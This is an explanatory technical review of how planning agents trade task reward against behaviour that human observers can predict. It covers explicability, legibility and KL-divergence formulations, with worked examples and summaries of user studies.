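# Trading off task reward against human-predictable behaviour in planning agents

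## Why would a good planner surprise the people around it?

A planning agent is a robot or program that works out a course of action before taking it, normally the one that collects the most of some numerical reward its designers chose. People who watch it or work beside it form expectations of what it will do, and the plan with the highest reward may not be the one they expect. Since the early 2010s, researchers in robotics and AI planning have looked for ways to make agents behave more as people expect, even if the agents collect less reward. They usually use the term "explicability" for how closely an agent's behaviour matches the expectations of an observer who knows its goal.

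*Explicable Policy Search* (Gong and Zhang, 2022) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical drone that has to fly to a destination while a person watches. In good weather she expects it to fly almost straight there, and it does. When a heavy wind she does not know about makes the straight flight impossible, the drone can follow either a smooth curve or a zigzag. The curve needs fewer sharp turns and is better for the task, but the zigzag stays closer to the straight line, and Gong and Zhang judge that she would find it more expected. The available route that best fits her expectation is therefore neither the best one for the task nor the one she actually expects.

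### The task in symbols

Researchers usually write a task like this as a Markov decision process (MDP), $M = (S, A, T, r, \rho, \gamma)$. $S$ is a set of states (for the drone, its possible positions and velocities) and $A$ is a set of actions. The transition function, or dynamics, $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward $r(s,a)$ is a number for each state and action, $\rho$ gives the probability of each starting state, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the drone example, the wind changes only $T$.

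A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. One run of a policy produces a trajectory $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$, and the total discounted reward along it is the return:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t).$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value. Since both the policy and the world may involve chance, the same policy can produce many trajectories. The trajectory distribution gives the probability of each:

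$$p(\tau) = \rho(s_0) \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The product includes both $\pi$ and $T$, so a person could correctly predict every one of the drone's control decisions and still be wrong about where it ends up because she has the wrong $T$.

An ordinary planner looks for the policy with the highest expected return, and that objective takes no account of observers. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues, 2023) makes this criticism of reinforcement learning, in which an agent finds its policy by trial and error. The usual objective does not favour behaviour that others can forecast, and many algorithms add a bonus for random action choice to help exploration, which makes behaviour harder to forecast.

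### Two models of one agent

Gong and Zhang model the observer with a second MDP. The agent's model $M_A$ has dynamics $T_A$ and reward $r_A$. The observer's model $M_H$ has the dynamics $T_H$ she believes in and her own reward $r_H$. The two models share states, actions, starting distribution and discount. The agent plans in $M_A$, but the observer expects it to do what a sensible agent would do in $M_H$.

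The formulations assume for convenience that the agent's model is correct. A drone with a faulty wind sensor would also surprise its observer, but in that case the observer's model would be the correct one.

The agent can use her model to guide its choice of plan, but it cannot rely on that model alone. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) explain in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a book on planning around people's mental models, that her model may contain plans the agent cannot carry out, or can carry out only with prohibitive effort. The straight flight through the wind is one such plan.

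*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) gives a compact condition for surprise. Let $C_H(\cdot)$ be the cost of a plan as reckoned in the observer's model, $\pi_A^*$ the best plan in the agent's model and $\pi_H^*$ the best plan in hers. The agent's behaviour is inexplicable to her when

$$C_H(\pi_A^*) > C_H(\pi_H^*).$$

In still air, the drone's curve would be needlessly long. If the two models were the same and both parties planned perfectly, the inequality could not hold. A good planner therefore surprises people only when its beliefs about the dynamics, its rewards, or its ability to work out the best plan differ from theirs.

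The evidence is strongest for the dynamics. Gong and Zhang showed people a self-driving car braking on an ordinary road, then asked which of several clips matched what they expected on a sleety day. Twelve of 14 chose a clip in which the car slowed down effectively, although in the simulated sleet it would not. Having just watched a car brake well may have influenced them. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The players crashed often and flew as though gravity were weaker than it was. Reddy and colleagues then searched for a version of the game's physics under which the same moves would have been close to optimal, and the version they found ran slower than the real game. When they used it to translate each player's inputs into the moves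 the player seemed to intend, landings went up and crashes went down. This is better evidence that the players misjudged the physics than the fit alone. Before they had this help, the players rated themselves an average of 4.58 out of 7 for intuitively understanding the physics, and 1.17 for not crashing. The players were flying the craft, so the result applies to observers only if people rely on the same intuitions when watching. That seems likely, but the study did not test it.

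A planner can surprise an observer when its reward differs from the one she expects it to have. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses a toy world with a rug in it to study how robots can learn what people want. If a robot's reward puts no weight on keeping off the rug, it takes the short way across and surprises an owner who minds about the rug, even though the two agree about the floor plan and the destination. Gong and Zhang allow for such differences as long as the observer still knows the goal. (If she has to work out which of several goals the agent is pursuing, the relevant property is legibility, which is how quickly the behaviour lets her do so.) But their simulated tests altered only the dynamics and kept the two rewards equal, so they provide little evidence about surprise caused by differences in reward.

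The remaining cause is computation. A planner may compare far more routes than a bystander can, and find a good one that would never occur to her even with a perfect map. Sreedharan and colleagues list this as a separate cause from missing knowledge. In practice the two are hard to distinguish. Reddy and colleagues point out that their players might have known the true physics but planned with something simpler because they lacked the capacity to use it. Both explanations predict the same mistakes, but they call for different remedies, since telling someone about the wind corrects a false belief and doesn't give them more time to think.

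### The noisily rational observer

An MDP has no slot for limited thinking. Gong and Zhang deal with it by assuming that the observer is *noisily rational*: she mostly expects good actions, and spreads some probability over worse ones. The standard formula is the softmax, also called the Boltzmann-rational model:

$$\pi_H(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\{\beta\, Q_H(s,a)\}}{\sum_{a'} \exp\{\beta\, Q_H(s,a')\}}.$$

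In her model, $Q_H(s,a)$ is the return the agent would get by taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well from then on. The parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly she expects the agent to choose the better action. If two actions differ in value by 1, she thinks them equally likely at $\beta = 0$. She gives the better one a probability of 0.73 at $\beta = 1$, about 0.88 at $\beta = 2$, and more than 0.99 at $\beta = 5$.

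Jeon and colleagues derive this formula, the softmax, by supposing that we know only how far short of the best reward a chooser falls on average. Many distributions over her choices fit that description. The softmax is the most spread-out of them, so using it adds the fewest assumptions to what we know. The further she falls short, the smaller $\beta$ becomes.

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) also gives direct evidence that people read behaviour this way. Sixteen people watched animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals. Each animation was paused partway, and viewers were asked which goal the dot was heading for. When the dot went round a wall that had an open gap, viewers rated the goal it could have reached faster through the gap as less likely, so they were evidently comparing its path with the efficient one. A softmax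 planner, inverted with Bayes' rule to infer goals from actions, closely matched these ratings. The version that fitted best had $\beta = 2$ and allowed the dot's goal to change occasionally. Baker and colleagues also cite work showing that infants of six to twelve months already expect moving shapes to take efficient routes. But the experimenters told viewers the rules of the maze, so the observer's model matched the true one. The study therefore supports the softmax as an account of how people reason within a model, but it did not test what happens when that model is wrong.

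A known weakness of the formula is that it treats error as random. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, imagine a commuter who can walk to work by route A, B or C. B is the best, but he takes A four days in a row. The softmax model still gives B a high probability on day five, because it assumes that his next action depends only on the current state and not on his past actions. Anyone who had watched him all week would expect A. Laidlaw and Dragan were modelling people, but the same problem arises when predicting what a delivery robot's neighbours expect of it, because they learn from what they see. Hanni and Zhang (2021), in *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*, give the example of a person who sees a robot fly and from then on expects it to fly when flying would help, even if she had no idea beforehand that it could. Their experiments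 confirmed that people revise their expectations as they watch. Gong and Zhang nevertheless keep the observer's beliefs fixed. They defend this for ingrained biases, which are slow to change, but concede that it fits badly when the observer merely lacked a piece of information.

### Entropy and KL divergence

Turning "surprising" into a number takes two quantities from information theory. The entropy of a distribution $p$ measures how uncertain its outcome is:

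$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x) \log p(x).$$

Suppose an agent passes an obstacle on the left or the right. If it goes each way half the time, the entropy of its choice is 0.69 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). If it goes left nine times in ten, the entropy is 0.33 nats, and if it always goes left, the entropy is zero.

Entropy describes the agent's behaviour by itself. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares that behaviour with something else, such as what an observer expects. It is the average, over outcomes drawn from $p$, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

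$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

It is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It is also asymmetric, so the order matters. Let $p$ be what the agent does and $q$ what the observer expects. If the agent splits evenly and she expects (0.9, 0.1), then

$$0.5 \log \frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \log \frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51 \text{ nats}.$$

Swap the roles, so that the agent goes left nine times in ten and she expects an even split:

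$$0.9 \log \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \log \frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37 \text{ nats}.$$

The agent that splits evenly does worse because half its runs end in an outcome to which she had given a one-in-ten chance. An agent that sometimes does what she thought impossible has infinite divergence from her expectation, whereas one that never does something she thought fairly likely, like the drone that never flies straight, can have finite divergence. The softmax helps by giving every available action some probability, but the divergence can still be infinite if her $T_H$ rules out a movement that the wind can cause.

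### Reward plus a weight times predictability

Most of the formulations are versions of one problem:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[R(\tau)] + \lambda\, P(\pi).$$

$P(\pi)$ is a score for how predictable the policy's behaviour is, and the trade-off weight $\lambda$ sets how much reward a unit of predictability is worth. At $\lambda = 0$ the agent is an ordinary planner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the drone's curve earns a return of 10 and has a predictability score of −4, while the zigzag earns 8 and scores −1. The totals are $10 - 4\lambda$ and $8 - \lambda$, so the agent chooses the zigzag once $\lambda$ exceeds $2/3$. The effect of a given $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the reward. If a designer doubles every reward in the task, an ordinary planner's choice stays the same, but this agent chooses the zigzag only when $\lambda$ exceeds $4/3$.

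The same algebra also appears outside work on human expectations. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) subtracts a KL divergence between the agent's policy and a reference policy from the reward, to bring prior knowledge about good solutions into learning. The choice of $P$ is what makes the problem about people.

Gong and Zhang use the negative KL divergence between the agent's trajectory distribution and the one the observer expects. Jarne Ornia and colleagues use the negative entropy rate, the average uncertainty per step about the next state given the states so far, and write the weight as $k$. Both terms favour predictable behaviour, but in different senses. A drone that flies the same curve every day has an entropy rate of zero, and anyone with a record of its past flights can forecast the next one, but it will still surprise a newcomer who expects a straight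 line. Ordinary usage seems to cover both senses. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 crowdworkers explained what it means to feel able to predict an AI system. Their answers pointed to several distinct aspects, and the resulting theory distinguishes epistemic from aleatory predictability. In the theory of uncertainty, "epistemic" refers to missing knowledge and "aleatory" to chance.

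One reason to give up some task reward for predictability is coordination. *Expectations of efficient actions bias social perception* describes expectations about what others will do next as crucial for fluid social interaction. Jarne Ornia and colleagues extend the point to robots, whose movements people and other machines must predict to work around them. They also warn that an unpredictable robot may cause accidents when people are near. Gong and Zhang expect a team to lose trust and some of its performance when an agent keeps disregarding what its human partners expect.

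These claims are all plausible, but the papers that make them use them more as motivation than as findings, and they need to be tested in experiments with people. The sleet study complicates the claim about safety, because most participants expected braking to work, and a car that did what they expected would have come dangerously close to the vehicle in front. Jarne Ornia and colleagues also acknowledge that predictability is not always desirable. As for coordination and trust, Gong and Zhang model the human as an onlooker who never acts, and the people who judged their finished driving policies rated recorded runs from 1 to 10. Such ratings can show which behaviour people prefer to watch, but a different experiment is needed to test whether people would work better beside the agent or trust it more.

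## How did robotics and planning first define expected behaviour?

Some of the earliest mathematical definitions of expected behaviour describe a hand reaching for an object. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) separated two properties that roboticists had tended to treat as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects, and legible if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. Planning researchers soon began to call predictability in this sense "explicability".

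Both definitions rely on a cost $C[\tau]$, which represents the observer's idea of efficient movement. For a reaching hand it might be the length of the path. She expects cheap paths, and finds costlier ones exponentially less likely:

$$\text{Predictability}(\tau) = \exp(-C[\tau]).$$

This is the noisily rational observer again, now judging whole paths instead of single actions.

Legibility uses the same cost to work backwards from movement to goal. Suppose the hand started at $S$ and has reached $Q$. Let $V_G(Q)$ be the cost of the cheapest path from $Q$ to a possible goal $G$, and $P(G)$ the observer's initial belief in that goal. Her belief after seeing the first part of the path is

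$$P(G \mid \tau_{S \to Q}) \propto \frac{\exp(-C[\tau_{S \to Q}] - V_G(Q))}{\exp(-V_G(S))}\, P(G).$$

The fraction compares the cheapest way to reach $G$ via the movement already seen with the cheapest way to reach it from the start. The legibility score averages her belief in the true goal $G^*$ over the whole movement:

$$\text{Legibility}(\tau) = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid \tau_{S \to \tau(t)})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}.$$

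The weight $f(t)$ can be the time remaining, so that early clues count for more.

### Reaching for one of two objects

A small example with invented numbers shows how the two scores can conflict. A hand is reaching for a target 4 units ahead and 1 unit to the right. Another object lies 4 units ahead and 1 unit to the left, and efficiency is measured by path length. The straight reach is 4.12 units long. When the hand is 1 unit ahead on that path, it is 3.09 units from the target and 3.25 from the other object, so an observer who began with even odds gives the target a probability of only 0.54. If the hand instead swings out to a point 1 unit ahead and 1 unit to the right, she gives the target a probability of 0.65. But this path is 4.41 units long, and its predictability score is a quarter lower than that of the straight reach. The hand has to move less efficiently than she would expect in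 order to show her sooner where it is going.

*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) describes an experiment on this conflict with 432 people recruited online. They watched videos in which a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reached for a goal. Some participants drew the path they expected, watched the video and rated from 1 to 7 how well the two matched. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and earlier correct answers scored higher.

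On this second task, the legible paths scored an average of 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have scored about 2.5. On the first task, people rated the predictable paths 0.8 points closer to what they had expected than the legible ones. Both effects were small, each explaining about 2% of the variation in the answers. For HERB, people expected the bent path at least as much as the direct one.

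To find out why, Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more novices how they thought HERB would reach, and got five different answers. One person expected the robot to move one joint at a time, another thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and a third expected it to push against that object as a prop. The predictability score is accurate only if its cost $C$ matches what observers expect, and these observers evidently did not share one cost.

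### How far a legible path may bend

The formula for the observer's belief is flawed because it never penalises wasted movement that favours the right goal. The cost of the movement so far, $C[\tau_{S \to Q}]$, is the same for every goal, so it cancels when the observer compares them. In the example above, a hand that swung 10 units to the right would travel 19.5 units, almost five times the length of the straight reach, yet her belief in the right goal would rise to 0.87.

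In *Generating Legible Motion*, also from 2013, Dragan and Srinivasa proved that there can be no limit to how far a robot departs from the predictable path to make its goal clearer. Their program starts from the most predictable path and changes it in small steps, each of which increases the legibility score. With two goals and a standard cost for smooth motion, every step pushes the path further from the wrong object, and another step can always raise the score. A real observer would at some point stop comparing the two goals and suspect that the robot was broken or doing something else.

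Their remedy was to restrict the search to paths whose cost stays below a limit $b$:

$$\max_\tau \; \text{Legibility}(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C[\tau] \le b.$$

They call the permitted set a trust region, because they trust their model of the observer only inside it. When a path reaches the limit, the program in effect maximises legibility minus a multiple of $C$, so the limit works much like a trade-off weight.

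Dragan and Srinivasa tested the idea by showing 320 people online a dot moving towards one of two goals, along either the most predictable path or one generated with the limit $b$ set to 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 or 320. People recognised the goal sooner as the limit rose to 40. Beyond that, the benefit levelled off rather than turning into the loss the researchers had predicted. At 320, people either guessed very early or waited until the end, which suggested that the middle of the path was confusing. In a follow-up, 90 people watched only the first half of the path and then named the goal. They were less confident at 320 than at 40, and much more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal. That belief is the stronger evidence for a limit, because the formula assumes that people expect the dot to reach one of the listed goals. The figure of 40 applies to one scene and one cost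 function, and Dragan and Srinivasa list how to choose the limit as an open problem.

A legible path can be unsafe even within the limit. With an obstacle added to the scene, the program moved the path closer to it than an observer would expect, because this distinguished the two goals better.

### Learning explicability from labels

People judge more than the shape of a robot's path. A robot that has to darken a room could close the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, point out that breaking the bulbs might be the optimal plan for a robot that has trouble moving around, and that the people in the room might not know this. They also note that two different plans can involve the same motions and still look different to a person, so scoring motion alone is not enough.

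Their work, which appeared at a robotics conference in 2017, uses classical planning. A classical planner describes the world as a set of facts. Each action has preconditions, effects and a cost, and nothing happens by chance. The goal is a set of facts to make true, and a plan is a sequence of actions that does so. Zhang and colleagues look for the plan $\pi$ that solves

$$\min_\pi \; \text{cost}(\pi) + \lambda\, \text{dist}(\pi, \pi_H),$$

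where $\pi_H$ is the plan the observer expects and $\lambda$ is the trade-off weight.

The robot does not know $\pi_H$. Zhang and colleagues use people's labels for plans to estimate the distance, without reconstructing the observer's model. They assume that a person makes sense of a plan by assigning each action to a task. In their example, a rover must store a resource and observe two places. If the rover drives to the resource and loads it, a person watching might label both actions "collect". If it then drives one square away and comes straight back, she may see no task that these moves could serve and leave them unlabelled. The explicability of a plan is the share of its actions that have a label. Zhang and colleagues also use "predictability" in a new sense, to mean the share of actions at which the person correctly anticipates the next task.

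A conditional random field, a statistical model that labels each item in a sequence using its neighbours as context, learns from labelled plans, using the name of each action and the state of the world after it. An existing planner called FastForward then uses the trained model during its search. At each state, it makes a rough plan for finishing the task, adds it to the steps already chosen, predicts the labels for the whole plan and combines the resulting scores with the estimated cost. The search stops at the first plan that reaches the goal, so it favours explicable plans but doesn't guarantee the best value of the objective.

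The method was tested on simulated rovers, with a program supplying the labels. The learned model's estimates were rough, mostly between 50% and 150% of the true scores, but still good enough to guide the planner to more explicable plans. When the search used the predictability score, the average plan grew slightly, from about 23.1 steps to 24.6.

In the test with people, a physical robot built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took the robot more effort to lift, but they looked the same as the light ones. When a heavy block stood apart from two light ones, the least-effort plan was to leave it in place and stack the light blocks on top, even though this took more actions. The explicable plan moved the heavy block. Thirteen people labelled videos of both kinds of plan for eight problems. They found a purpose for 97.3% of the actions in the explicable plans and 77.8% in the least-effort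 plans, and gave them overall scores of 9.65 and 6.92 out of 10. The gap is large partly because Zhang and colleagues chose problems in which the least-effort plan was likely to look odd. The only label was "building tower", so the test shows little about how well people could guess the next task.

### Measuring the distance from an expected plan

In some settings, such as factories with set procedures or roads with traffic rules, designers already have a good idea of what people expect. *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) therefore assumes that the robot has the observer's model as well as its own. The observer expects the plans with the lowest cost in her model. The objective is again a sum, $c(\pi) + \delta^*(\pi, \pi_H)$, in which $\delta^*$ is the unknown penalty for departing from her expectation.

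Kulkarni and colleagues estimate $\delta^*$ from three simpler distances. The action distance compares the sets of actions in the two plans:

$$\delta_A(\pi, \pi_H) = 1 - \frac{|A(\pi) \cap A(\pi_H)|}{|A(\pi) \cup A(\pi_H)|}.$$

The action distance between two plans is 0 if they use the same actions and 1 if they share none. The causal-link distance applies the same formula to the plans' causal links, which connect an action that makes a fact true to a later action that needs it. The state-sequence distance compares the facts true after each step and averages the differences, counting the extra steps of a longer plan as completely different.

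No single measure of the distance between plans is enough. For example, a self-driving car that changes lanes and only then switches on its indicator uses the same actions as one that signals first, so the action distance between the two plans is zero. The state-sequence distance is greater than zero because the first car changes lanes with its indicator off.

The researchers asked people to mark each action in a set of plans as explicable or not, then trained a regression model to predict the share of explicable actions from the three distances. For the car, 20 licensed drivers produced 159 scores. The drivers also answered eight questions about how such a car should behave, and a researcher wrote the majority answers into the observer's model, leaving out two questions that split the drivers. One was whether the car should signal whenever it starts to swerve from the centre of its lane.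 The best regression model explained 90% of the variation in scores for the car and 75% for a delivery robot, for which there were only 40 training examples.

A plan's explicability can fall as well as rise as the plan gets longer. For example, a car that turns into a space and parks has a perfect score until it switches on its indicator afterwards. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore let their search continue after it finds a first plan. The search explores plans up to a maximum cost, guided by predicted explicability, and returns better ones as it finds them. Their stated objective adds cost to distance, but the search instead limits cost, much as Dragan and Srinivasa limited departures from the predictable path.

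Ten people scored the car's plans on 13 new problems and gave the explicable plan a higher score than the most efficient one every time. The two plans were equally efficient in six problems, and the explicable plan was less efficient in the other seven.

In a short version of the paper under the same title, Kulkarni, Zha and colleagues (2019) describe a delivery robot that could carry a drink and an electronic device on one tray, at the risk of spilling the drink, or make separate trips. The explicable plans used separate trips, which were always less efficient, but people scored these plans higher.

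This result is harder to interpret than the one for the car. The observer's model penalized the risk of a spill, and the robot's model apparently did not. If the risk is real, a designer could add the same penalty to the robot's model, and the robot would make separate trips even when nobody was watching. The broken bulbs are similar, since most people would object to them even if they expected them. Signalling before a lane change is a better example of explicability, because its purpose is to tell other people what the car will do.

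### One observer with several hypotheses

Dragan and colleagues had assumed an observer who knows how the robot works but not its goal, while the planning researchers had assumed one who knows the goal but may be wrong about how the robot works. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, cover both cases with a single observer. She considers several possible models of the agent, which may differ in their goals, costs or dynamics, and updates her belief in each as she watches. She also assigns some probability to a hypothesis $M^0$, that the agent follows a model she has not thought of. Because such an agent could do anything, $M^0$ gives every possible behaviour the same small probability.

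Three measures then follow from what she believes after seeing the first part of a trajectory, $\tau_{\text{pre}}$:

- Explicability is her total belief in the models she had in mind, $1 - P(M^0 \mid \tau_{\text{pre}})$.
- Legibility is her belief in the true value of whatever the agent wants to communicate, such as its goal.
- Predictability is the probability she gives to the rest of the trajectory, $P(\tau_{\text{post}} \mid \tau_{\text{pre}})$.

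Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate the measures with an office robot that may be fetching coffee or mail. A smaller version, which is easy to calculate by hand, uses a grid with two rows and five columns. The robot starts in column 3 of the top row. Coffee is in column 2 of the bottom row and mail is in column 4. The robot can move left, right or down and never revisits a square, so its route depends only on where it moves down and where it stops.

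Suppose it is fetching coffee. Coming down in column 3 or column 2 takes two moves in all. Going to column 1, down and back takes four. Let the observer be noisily rational with $\beta = 1$, and let her begin with a belief of 0.45 in coffee, 0.45 in mail and 0.10 in $M^0$, which makes all ten routes equally likely. Once the robot reaches the bottom row, the measures are:

| Column where it comes down | Explicability | Legibility | Legibility without $M^0$ | Predictability |
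|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

Coming straight down is highly explicable because it suits both errands, but for the same reason she can't tell from it which errand the robot is on. Column 2 does well on all three measures. Without $M^0$, the detour through column 1 is exactly as legible as the direct route through column 2, because it takes two more moves whichever errand the robot is on, and the extra moves cancel out. When $M^0$ is included, the detour raises her belief that something unknown is going on from 0.10 to 0.40, and it loses most of its advantage.

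This explains the trouble Dragan and Srinivasa had with runaway paths. Their formula in effect gives $M^0$ a prior of zero, so its observer could never conclude that the robot was heading for neither goal, although many of their participants did. Sreedharan and colleagues infer that inexplicable plans are also illegible. That seems right as a general tendency, although in the grid the detour is still slightly more legible than coming straight down.

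The earlier definition of explicability is also a special case. If the observer considers only one model and judges complete plans, the score depends on how probable the plan is under that model. With a softmax observer, that probability falls as the plan's cost rises above that of the best plan, which gives a distance of the kind planners had used. But the probability also depends on the alternatives. A plan two steps longer than the best one is more surprising if the agent had twenty better plans available than if it had one, and the distance from the nearest expected plan doesn't reflect this difference.

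The formulation is theoretical, and Sreedharan and colleagues did not test it on people. It also covers only single encounters, in which the observer does not suspect the agent of acting for her benefit. If she did, she might excuse a detour as an attempt to communicate.

### Legible plans from ordinary planners

Most of these methods needed a specially built or modified planner. Persiani and Hellström's *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* shows how to find legible plans with existing planners. The method works on any problem written in PDDL, the standard language for classical planning.

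It first asks a planner for many different plans that reach the true goal, up to 200 in their tests. It then translates the task into the observer's model, which may lack some of the details the robot knows. For each plan, it takes the first action, the first two actions and so on, and estimates which goal she would infer at each point. To do this, it calculates a ratio for every candidate goal:

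$$R = \frac{\text{cost of the cheapest plan for the goal}}{\text{cost of the cheapest plan for the goal that includes the observed actions}}.$$

$R$ is 1 if the actions lie on a best route to the goal, and it shrinks as the detour grows. A softmax turns the ratios into probabilities. The method then averages legibility over the steps of each plan, subtracts a weight $\gamma$ times the plan's length, and picks the plan with the highest total.

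Persiani and Hellström tested this on nine standard planning domains. With 200 plans to choose from and $\gamma = 0$, the chosen plans were on average 1.54 times as legible as the task-optimal ones and 2.09 times as long, but results varied widely between domains. When the simulated observer saw every action, plans in a kitchen domain became 1.43 times as legible and 1.26 times as long. In a block-stacking domain, they became 2.44 times as legible but more than six times as long, because the robot could raise its score by adding pointless loops of actions. This is the same runaway-path problem as before, and the weight $\gamma$ serves the same purpose as the earlier limit. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the average plan was 1.36 times as long and 1.16 times as legible, and with $\gamma = 0.1$, the chosen plans hardly differed from the task-optimal ones.

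All the observers in these tests were simulated. Persiani and Hellström represented what the observers didn't know by deleting up to 80% of the actions and details they would have seen. The results therefore measure how much legibility the formula can add and what is lost in exchange. Persiani and Hellström leave it to future work to test whether people would recognise the goals any sooner.

### Chance, continuous actions and unknown observers

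The methods for plans treat actions as symbols, which suits "load" and "unload" but not steering or braking. If a car brakes with 31% of its full force where the observer expected 30%, the action distance treats these as unrelated actions, just as if the car had accelerated. Dragan and Srinivasa's method handles continuous movement, but it needs the lowest cost from every point to every goal, and they had an exact formula for this only with simple cost functions. They expected to need approximations for an arm with many joints moving among obstacles.

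Every method also needs to get its observer from somewhere. Dragan and Srinivasa assumed a cost function, which failed for HERB. Kulkarni and colleagues relied on a questionnaire or an expert's judgement, and Persiani and Hellström took the observer's model as given. Zhang and colleagues could do without a model, but they needed labelled plans from the domain in question and a list of tasks fixed in advance. A robot that meets a stranger has none of these. (It could explain its plan to her instead, which changes her expectations and leaves the plan alone.)

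The most basic difficulty is randomness in the agent's environment. Persiani and Hellström cite earlier work that extended legibility to MDPs, but the explicability methods of Zhang and Kulkarni compare one fixed plan with another. A drone in gusty wind has no single plan to compare, so a measure of surprise must account for how likely each trajectory is under both the agent's model and the observer's.

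## How is surprise measured as a divergence between trajectory distributions?

To allow for chance, Gong and Zhang compare two distributions instead of two plans. Let $p_A(\tau)$ be the probability of trajectory $\tau$ when the agent follows its policy, and let $p_H(\tau)$ be the probability the observer gives to the same trajectory. The agent looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_A}[R(\tau)] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_A \,\|\, p_H).$$

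The divergence is an average over the agent's own runs, and it is zero when every trajectory occurs exactly as often as the human expects. If the best policy for the task already meets that condition, the agent gives up no task reward by being predictable.

### Splitting the divergence into steps

Both probabilities are products over time steps, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum. The two models share a starting distribution, which cancels. What remains is the chain rule for KL divergence:

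$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_A \| p_H) = \mathbb{E}_{p_A} \sum_t \Big[ \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, \pi_H(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)}_{\text{action term}} + \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T_A(\cdot \mid s_t,a_t) \,\|\, T_H(\cdot \mid s_t,a_t)\big)}_{\text{dynamics term}} \Big].$$

The action term compares the agent's choices with those the human expects, and the dynamics term compares where an action leads with where she thinks it leads.

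Suppose the drone flies through a gap between two buildings, just as she expects. Gusts blow it off course half the time, but she thinks this happens one time in twenty. The action term is zero, and the dynamics term is

$$0.5 \log \frac{0.5}{0.95} + 0.5 \log \frac{0.5}{0.05} \approx 0.83 \text{ nats}$$

every time the drone uses the gap. The only way to avoid this penalty is to go somewhere else. Gong and Zhang point out that their objective gives the agent an incentive to avoid places where the two policies or the two dynamics differ. An agent might therefore stay out of a useful area only because people misunderstand it.

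Gong and Zhang also infer that the agent will prefer the more random parts of its environment, where its choice of action matters less. They rewrite the negative divergence as the average log-probability the observer gives to the agent's behaviour, plus the entropy of the policy and the entropy of the environment. The inference fails if she sees the agent's actions as well as its states and judges the noise correctly. Wind raises the entropy of the environment, but it lowers her average log-probability for the next state by exactly the same amount, so the dynamics term is zero with or without wind. Their reasoning works better when she sees only the states, because if the wind alone determines where a drone goes next, its flights look the same to her whatever it tries to do.

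When the agent and the observer agree about the dynamics, the dynamics term vanishes everywhere:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_A \| p_H) = \mathbb{E}_{p_A} \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, \pi_H(\cdot \mid s_t)\big).$$

*Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* (2016) derives this identity for robot control, and *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare agents built on language models. The average covers only the states the agent visits, so the agent is not penalised for odd behaviour in a state it never reaches. However, a difference of just 0.01 nats per step adds up to 5 nats over 500 steps. The sum also has no discount factor, unlike the return, so a distant surprise counts as much as an immediate one. Gong and Zhang discount both when they compute a policy, and acknowledge that this only approximates their original objective.

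If the observer believes the air is perfectly still, any chance of a gust makes the divergence infinite, and lowering $\lambda$ does not help unless it is exactly zero. When every route is windy, every policy scores minus infinity and the objective cannot rank them. One fix is to set a minimum, or floor, for her probabilities. *MINI-PSYCH-AGENT* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which scores language models against a model of human choices, uses a floor of $10^{-12}$. With that floor, an outcome she has ruled out but that always happens adds 27.6 nats to the divergence. A floor of $10^{-3}$ would reduce this to 6.9 nats. At $\lambda = 1$, an extra return of 10 would outweigh the smaller penalty but not the larger one, so a designer who picks a floor for numerical convenience may also be changing what the agent does.

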